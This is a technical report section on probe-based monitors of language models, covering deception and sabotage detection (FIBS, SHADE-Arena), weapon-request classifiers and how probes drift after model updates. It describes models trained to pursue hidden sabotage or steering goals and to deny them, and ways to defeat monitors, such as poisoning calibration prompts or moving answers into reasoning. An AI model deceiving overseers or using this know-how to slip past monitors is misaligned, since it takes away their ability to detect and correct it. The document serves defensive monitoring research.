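A monitor can prompt the model with a question and read the resulting activations instead of searching for the signal. Tillman and Mossing tested this method, which they call "prompted probing", on GPT-4o. They added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained a linear probe on the last token before the model's answer. On harassment, violence, film reviews and wrong answers to factual questions, these probes did better than probes on the last token of the text alone. The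 gain was largest with few labelled examples.

Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information from many earlier tokens into the last one, as the fixed phrase about lies seemed to do for truth probes. In effect, the model's attention does the pooling, and it can use far more computation than a pooling formula.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a large system built around this idea. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half end in a statement that the model should know is false. The researchers made about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the answer "Yes" or "No" to an existing conversation. Either answer can be true or false, depending on the conversation, so a probe can't succeed by recognising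 the word. A truthful confession of an earlier lie counts as honest, which should reduce the false alarms that confessions caused for the standard deception probe.

To monitor an agent, the researchers insert a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and supply the answer themselves. The probe reads only this question and answer. Their wording is the same after step 300 as after step 3, so the probe always reads the same phase of text in the same format.

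The earlier conversation can still raise or lower the scores. To remove this bias, the researchers score both possible answers and subtract:

contrast = s(conversation, question, "No.") − s(conversation, question, "Yes.")

For a linear probe, this contrast equals w·(h_No − h_Yes), so the constant b cancels, as does anything the conversation adds equally to both activations. Suppose false answers normally score 2 and true ones −2, but a long session about hacking adds 3 to every score. An honest agent's "No." now scores 1, and a threshold of 0 would flag it. A "Yes." from the same agent would be false and would score 5, so the contrast is 1 − 5 = −4, the same as without the shift. If the agent has sabotaged the task, "No." is the false answer and the contrast is +4.

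The subtraction can't correct a rotated direction or a shift that affects the two answers differently. The FIBS study's linear and MLP probes convert scores to probabilities before subtracting, so even a shift shared by both answers cancels only approximately.

Small models were sensitive to the wording of the question. On a sabotage test, changing the wording moved AUROC by up to 0.33 for Qwen3.5-2B but by at most 0.06 for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. On BashArena, a test with longer episodes, a question that named "a hidden side task" worked best for nearly every probe, but a developer who doesn't know what misbehaviour to expect can't write such a specific question.

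With a follow-up question, the model has to process extra tokens for every check, and it has to do so twice if the monitor uses the contrast. Tillman and Mossing also warn that the question might prompt a deceptive model to hide unsafe outputs, a risk that a probe on the original tokens avoids.

### Keeping or removing earlier reasoning

When someone asks an agent a follow-up question, the chat software may keep or remove the agent's earlier reasoning. The chat templates for Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models remove it by default, while the template for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 keeps it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested both keeping and removing the reasoning on Nemotron-3 and got opposite results on two tasks.

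On sabotage, keeping the reasoning made the probes worse for the smaller models. AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.17 on Nemotron-3 Nano, to between 0.47 and 0.60, and by 0.03 to 0.08 on the mid-sized Super. It changed by less than 0.02 on Ultra, the largest. Only 5.5% of the training transcripts contained reasoning, so the cause may be that the longer context differed from most of the probes' training data.

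The second task used multiple-choice questions that the model could answer consistently. The researchers told it that an answer key marked a particular letter, sometimes the wrong one, and later asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. Keeping the reasoning raised AUROC for every probe. In this task the reasoning often mentions the answer key, so a monitor that read the reasoning could also find evidence of what influenced the answer.

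A developer should therefore train and test a follow-up probe with the same template that the deployed model uses. A probe that works when the template removes reasoning could fail if a software update makes the template keep the reasoning, even though the probe still reads from the same point.

### Combining layers

Pooling over layers removes the need to choose a single one. The FIBS study compared four probes that read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The two simpler probes, one linear and one MLP, read only the last token of the supplied answer. The linear probe fits a separate logistic regression to each layer and averages the results, so each layer has its own direction. The MLP probe does the same with a small non-linear network at each layer.

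The other two read every token of the question and answer. The covariance probe joins the six layers' activations at each token into one long vector and compresses it to 64 numbers, gₜ. It then computes the mean ḡ and the covariance

C = (1/n) · Σₜ (gₜ − ḡ)(gₜ − ḡ)ᵀ

which records which of the 64 features rise and fall together across the tokens. A linear classifier reads the mean and 256 features derived from C. This ignores the order of the tokens. The axial probe keeps the order. It is a small transformer with four blocks, each of which attends first across tokens and then across layers.

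The main test, SHADE-Arena, gives an agent an ordinary task and, in half the episodes, a secret second task, such as sending $5,000 to an outsider's account. A language model labelled the step where the sabotage began. The probes had to separate that step and all later ones from earlier steps and from honest episodes. The table compares the probes' SHADE-Arena results on two of the largest models with their scores on held-out FIBS data, where the linear and MLP figures are averages over single layers.

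| Probe | AUROC on held-out FIBS data (Qwen3.5-397B) | Sabotage AUROC (Kimi K3) | Sabotage steps caught at 1% false positives (Kimi K3) | Sabotage steps caught at 1% false positives (Nemotron-3 Ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.925 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP | 0.956 | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Covariance | 0.997 | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 0.998 | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

The more complex probes were much better on data like their training data, but this advantage did not always carry over to sabotage. On Kimi K3 they caught about four times as many sabotage steps as the linear probe, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear probe caught the most. On the larger models other than Kimi K3, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The linear probes might improve with better tuning, since their error was still falling at the highest learning rate tested.

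The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the model's activations could contain information from the system prompt that assigned the secret task, which the text monitors didn't see. But that instruction was present before the sabotage began, so detecting it alone would not have separated the early steps from the later ones.

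Much of the success may come from the question itself. A baseline that uses only the probability the model gives to "Yes" or "No", with no probe, detected whether models were denying a hidden goal about as well as the axial probe (median AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.908). On sabotage, however, the best probe for each of the three largest models caught more steps than this baseline at a 1% false positive rate.

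A probe can also combine layers and tokens without a follow-up question. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, pooled the tokens within each layer into one vector, then pooled the layers' vectors into one and applied a linear classifier. They tested three ways of pooling on ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 real user prompts labeled for toxicity. The table gives F1 as a percentage. The probes in the last column were trained on WildGuardMix, a different safety dataset.

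| Pooling | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.2-3B, trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean or maximum | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| One learned weight per token and layer | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 72.9 |

Learned selection clearly helped, especially on unfamiliar data. The most accurate version added up to 35 million parameters, compared with 0.1 million for the middle version, so its size may explain part of its advantage. This version raised the time per prompt on Llama from 26 to 40 milliseconds, still far below the 123 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3.

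The middle version would probably struggle on long inputs. It calculates each weight as

aₜ = exp(tanh(u·hₜ)) / Σⱼ exp(tanh(u·hⱼ))

where u is a learned vector. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no token can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In the earlier 10,000-token example, even the most favourable weights would raise the pooled score only from 0.005 to 0.037.

For toxic prompts, this version spread most of its layer weight over the last 12 of the model's 28 layers (17 to 28), then applied a single direction to the weighted sum. So one direction can use contributions from many late layers, which fits the earlier finding that probes transfer well between neighbouring layers. But this doesn't show that the same direction would work on each layer alone.

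### When the direction itself changes

Pooling a linear probe's scores can't correct for a change in the direction that represents harm, because every score is computed with the same weight vector w. If the direction for harm in the answer is perpendicular to the one in the prompt, neither the mean nor the maximum of a prompt-trained probe's scores can separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

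Multi-head attention and MultiMax could work better because each head has its own value vector, so one head could learn the prompt's direction and another the answer's. But like any combined probe, they would need labelled examples from both phases.

The linear baselines in the Gemini study help to separate the problem of location from the problem of a changed direction. Both probes learned their direction by fitting the mean score on short prompts, and differed only in how they pooled scores at test time. Replacing the mean with a moving average cut the share of missed long attacks from 99% to under 2%. The moving average also flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, far below its rate on attacks. The direction learned from short prompts could still pick out a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, so the mean failed on long prompts almost entirely because of location.

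The same probe wrongly flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected design. The linear direction may have been too crude to separate these conversations from attacks, or Kramár and colleagues may have trained the probe badly. On the public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes.

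The FIBS results are consistent with this. The linear probe in FIBS reads one known token, so it doesn't have to find the relevant position, and on most large models it did nearly as well as the probes that read more tokens. On Kimi K3, an MLP probe reading the same token recovered about half of the gap in AUROC. The linear probe therefore struggled on that model at least partly because a linear boundary separated the classes poorly, which reading more tokens would not necessarily fix.

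Neither study tested a linear probe trained on prompts and then pooled over reasoning or answers, where a changed direction is a greater concern. A follow-up question allows the probe to be read in the kind of phase it was trained on, but the direction may still change meaning. Lampinen and colleagues also read their factuality probe at the answer to an added yes/no question, and its ranking still reversed after some conversations.

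Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detection also depended on the model's role. They trained a Qwen3.6-27B model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, at a 2% false-positive rate, when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, but it caught only 2% of denials of the same goal when the user was on the free tier. The model may not represent the goal as its own in the free-tier role, in which case its denials were not lies. An auditor who asked only as a free-tier customer would probably have missed the goal, however many tokens and layers the probe combined.

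## Running a probe as a live monitor

A live monitor scores tokens as the model writes and can raise an alarm at any of them. A dataset's AUROC doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless conversations, or whether its alarms would come early enough to prevent anything. A probe that transfers imperfectly can keep a high AUROC and still do badly on both.

### How false alarms add up

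Suppose each token of a harmless reply has a probability p of raising a false alarm, independently of the other tokens. In a reply of n tokens,

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false alarms are independent across tokens, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token would raise at least one false alarm in 86% of 2,000-token replies. Reducing that to 1% of replies would require a per-token rate of about one in 200,000.

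Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives limits that hold for any correlation: the chance of a false alarm in a reply lies between p and np, or 1 if np is larger. Here that range is 0.1% to 100%, so knowing the error rate per token barely narrows down the rate per reply. If false alarms came in blocks of 50 tokens, each reply would have only 40 independent chances of one, and 3.9% of replies would have a false alarm.

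For an agent, errors can also add up over repeated attempts at a task. In the same work, an agent tried each AgentDojo task ten times, and the threshold was set on the highest score among a task's harmless attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of tasks with harmless attempts, it flagged none of the 38 tasks in which an attack succeeded.

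Smoothing helps because random errors partly cancel. Suppose harmless tokens have independent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful passage of 16 tokens raises the mean to 2. A monitor that checks each token separately needs a threshold of 4.42 to limit false alarms to 1% of harmless 2,000-token replies, and catches the passage only about 12% of the time. An average over 16 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the threshold can drop to 1.1 and the monitor catches the passage almost every time. Real gains are smaller, because averaging can't cancel errors that neighbouring tokens share.

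The most direct way to deal with correlation is to count alarms per reply when setting the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, run a monitor over n complete harmless texts and choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of texts with at least one alarm and ε is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. With 999 texts and ε = 1%, up to nine may raise an alarm. A text counts once however many of its tokens cross the threshold, so the correlation needs no separate estimate. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and it holds only if later texts resemble the calibration texts.

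Schirmer and colleagues used scores from separate verifier models instead of probes. On mathematical solutions, a single threshold on these scores flagged wrong answers about halfway through the solution. A more complex method, with a statistical model for each step, caught more wrong answers but much later. They note that a fixed threshold ignores any trend in the scores over time, and suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

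A threshold set on answers can give many more false alarms on reasoning traces just because the traces are longer, even if the probe transfers perfectly. If tokens are independent and the threshold gives false alarms on 1% of 500-token answers, it gives them on 9.6% of 5,000-token traces.

### Detection and early warning

An alarm can be correct but come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) defines the onset of a failure as its first token. Failure detection means raising an alarm once the failure has started, and early warning means raising one before the onset. AUROC usually measures only a third task, classifying the finished reply.

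Their test case was repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop until it reaches its token limit. They sampled ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every reply in the test sets that had hit the limit. They trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before each loop, and set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy replies in a validation set raised an alarm.

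| Monitor | AUROC | Loops with any alarm | First alarm before the onset | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule, Apertus | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Probe, Apertus | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Probe, Llama | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Probe, Mistral | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The length rule raises an alarm when a reply reaches the 4,096-token limit. It classifies replies almost perfectly, but its alarm comes too late to serve as a warning. The Mistral probe also detects well but is poor at giving early warning. Alarms at random tokens would come before the onset 17% of the time on Mistral, 25% on Apertus and 34% on Llama. All three probes beat these rates, so they had some advance signal.

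AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing a layer. On Apertus, it stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the onset as the probe at the worst layer.

Stricter thresholds reduced early warning much more than detection. With false alarms limited to 1% of healthy replies, the Llama probe still caught 97% of loops, but only 18% of its first alarms came before the onset. The effect was similar on programming and medical questions left out of training, where the probe's AUROC rounded to 1.000 and it caught every loop, but only 20% of its first alarms were early. Requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row, with a new threshold for each, did not make the first alarm earlier.

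Some of the early warnings may reflect the length of the reply, because loops on Apertus and Llama usually began after a healthy reply would have ended. Nobody has repeated the test on deception or harmful answers, where it is harder to mark the onset. An early warning is necessary to protect users who see each token as it appears, but detection is enough if the software holds back the answer until the probe has scored it.

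### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic has published two studies of probes for blocking requests about dangerous weapons. For *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. The probes read only the prompt. With a moving average over token scores, a linear probe did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. The researchers gave about 0.1% as an illustrative figure for the probe, because the models' designs are confidential. People wrote the test attacks to fool other classifiers, so the results don't show how well the probes resist attacks aimed at them.

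The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also monitors the reply as the model writes it. At each token, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one vector and computes a weighted sum of its entries. During training, the researchers average these sums over 16 consecutive tokens. In use, they switch to a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Probes that read fewer layers missed more.

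Training a probe for this purpose raises a labelling problem, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may open identically before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm in the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore give the error at token t a weight proportional to

exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score and τ is set to 1. A token that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. This makes sense for a monitor that should stop harmful text when it appears. It is less suitable for early warning, since training gives the probe little reason to raise its score beforehand.

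In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges,

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

The table compares this system with three that use no probe.

| System | Compute, relative to previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
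|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is a reduction in added compute. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1%, down from 23.7% for the original system.

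The refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most about 0.05% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the original published system, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%. Both of the other systems without a probe refused less traffic than the new one.

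The evidence for better security is weak. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. The published results also treat each exchange as a whole, so they don't show whether the probe works equally well on prompts, reasoning and answers.

### Monitors with adjustable cost

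A cascade can also run inside a single probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that capture how coordinates act together:

score = w₀ + w₁·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

Here z is the average activation over the prompt, each uₖᵣ is a learned direction, and k runs from 2 to the highest power. The researchers fit the linear part first, freeze it, and then fit one power at a time, so the score is usable wherever the calculation stops. A developer can fix the number of terms or let it depend on the prompt. With a margin of 0.1, for example, the calculation stops if the linear part gives a probability of 0.97, but continues to the squared terms if it gives 0.6.

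On WildGuardMix, the full version was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for some models and categories of harm. The early-stopping version did about as well as the full one and used slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

Early stopping is risky when a probe is used at a layer, token position or phase it wasn't trained on. If all the scores drop in a new phase, the linear part may be confidently wrong, and the calculation ends before the extra terms can correct it. Any cascade has this weakness, including Anthropic's and the one tested on Gemini, because the second stage never processes what the first stage has dismissed. Developers should therefore test the first stage separately in every phase.

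### What a model update does

Developers often fine-tune or compress a model after training a probe on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two models, at six layers, and ran them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases when the weights were stored at lower precision, but in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. Probes for private information degraded most and refusal probes least.

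For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that most of the information was still in the activations, but along a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map between their activations.

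Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 updates of public models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a check based on AUROC would have missed the problem. Repairing the probes by mapping the new activations back to the old ones preserved AUROC but often left the false-positive rate far from 1%.

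Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target, provided that nobody had tampered with the prompts. A 1% target allows ten of 1,000 stored prompts to raise an alarm. If an attacker replaces ten of them with harmful prompts that score very high, those ten account for all the allowed alarms, and the new threshold ends up far too high. In Shire and Kim's test, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

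### A validation procedure

These findings suggest the following procedure for a new monitor:

1. Decide what counts as one alarm (a reply, a session or a task) and when the alarm must arrive to be useful.
2. Record the same conversations at several layers, positions and phases, train a probe at each read-out point, and test every probe at every point. Keep each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.
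3. Leave out one whole phase at a time, train on the others, and test on the phase left out.
4. Set a separate threshold for each phase, counting alarms over whole harmless texts of realistic length.
5. Report recall at those thresholds, giving the worst cell along with the average, and record how many alarms came in time.
6. Repeat the tests after every model update, using harmless texts to check the thresholds and labelled harmful ones to check recall.

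Step 2 requires training only 36 probes, one for each read-out point (six layers × two positions × three phases), even though the matrix has 1,296 cells.

This example uses an invented monitor for an office agent that might send confidential files to an outsider. The phases are the prompt, the reasoning and the tool call. The developer has already chosen a layer and allows false alarms in 0.5% of harmless sessions in each phase, which limits the total to 1.5%. Setting each threshold requires at least 199 harmless sessions by Schirmer and colleagues' rule, or 598 to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is within the 0.5% limit. The table shows the percentage of harmful sessions caught, with the threshold reset for each cell.

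| Trained on | Prompt | Reasoning | Tool call | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 90 | 72 | 31 | 64 | 31 |
| Reasoning | 74 | 88 | 54 | 72 | 54 |
| Tool call | 35 | 52 | 87 | 58 | 35 |
| All three phases | 87 | 85 | 80 | 84 | 80 |
| The two other phases | 76 | 70 | 56 | 67 | 56 |

The probe trained on prompts catches 64% on average but only 31% at the tool call, which is the last chance to stop the files from leaving. A probe trained at the tool call catches 87%, so retraining would solve most of the problem. The last row estimates how well a combined probe would do in a phase nobody planned for, such as a summary the agent writes to its own memory. The developer can expect it to catch roughly 56–76% there, compared with 80–87% in phases included in training.

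Suppose the developer uses the probe trained on all three phases and applies the prompt's threshold everywhere. False alarms rise to 6% in the reasoning, which is longer and has higher scores. At the tool call, false alarms fall to 0.1%, but recall drops from 80% to 62%. Setting a separate threshold for each phase avoids both problems. An alarm during the tool call is useful only if the software waits for the score before running the call. Otherwise, only alarms in the prompt and reasoning are useful.

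With 50 harmful sessions in a cell, a true recall of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the worst of many cells will often look bad by chance. Retesting that cell on new sessions would show whether the weakness is real.

A few months later, the company fine-tunes the agent. The old thresholds now flag 4% of harmless reasoning traces, and resetting them on stored sessions brings this back to 0.5%. But recall at the tool call has fallen to 60% on the labelled harmful sessions, so the developer also has to retrain the probe.

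### One general probe or one for each phase

Training a separate probe for each phase usually gives the highest recall when the developer has enough labelled examples. In the invented example, the three separate probes average 88%, compared with 84% for the combined probe. Separate probes can also work when a direction reverses between phases, which no single linear probe can do. They take up almost no memory. With activations of 4,096 numbers, three probes need 12,291 weights and constants in total.

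Using a separate probe for each phase takes more work, mainly in labeling, since every phase needs its own harmful and harmless examples. The software must also identify the current phase correctly. An attacker who persuades the model to write its answer inside the reasoning could cause the wrong probe to score it. If a software update adds a new phase, there will be no probe for it.

A single general probe learns from all the examples at once and gives some protection in phases it was not trained on. Anthropic's production probe works this way, using one set of weights for the whole exchange. Ying and colleagues found that one probe could detect several kinds of lying, which also supports this approach, although they varied the dataset and not the phase. A general probe may also last longer if it reads something more stable than raw activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable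 White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples, and Shire and Kim report that this reduced the change in AUROC after updates.

A sensible default is a probe trained on all phases, with a threshold for each phase, plus a dedicated probe wherever the matrix shows enough improvement to justify one. For the office agent, that is the tool call, where a dedicated probe would cut the share of missed thefts from 20% to 13%. Running both probes there would require dividing the 0.5% false-alarm allowance between them, so the developer should first check that the pair catches more thefts than the dedicated probe alone at the same total false-alarm rate.
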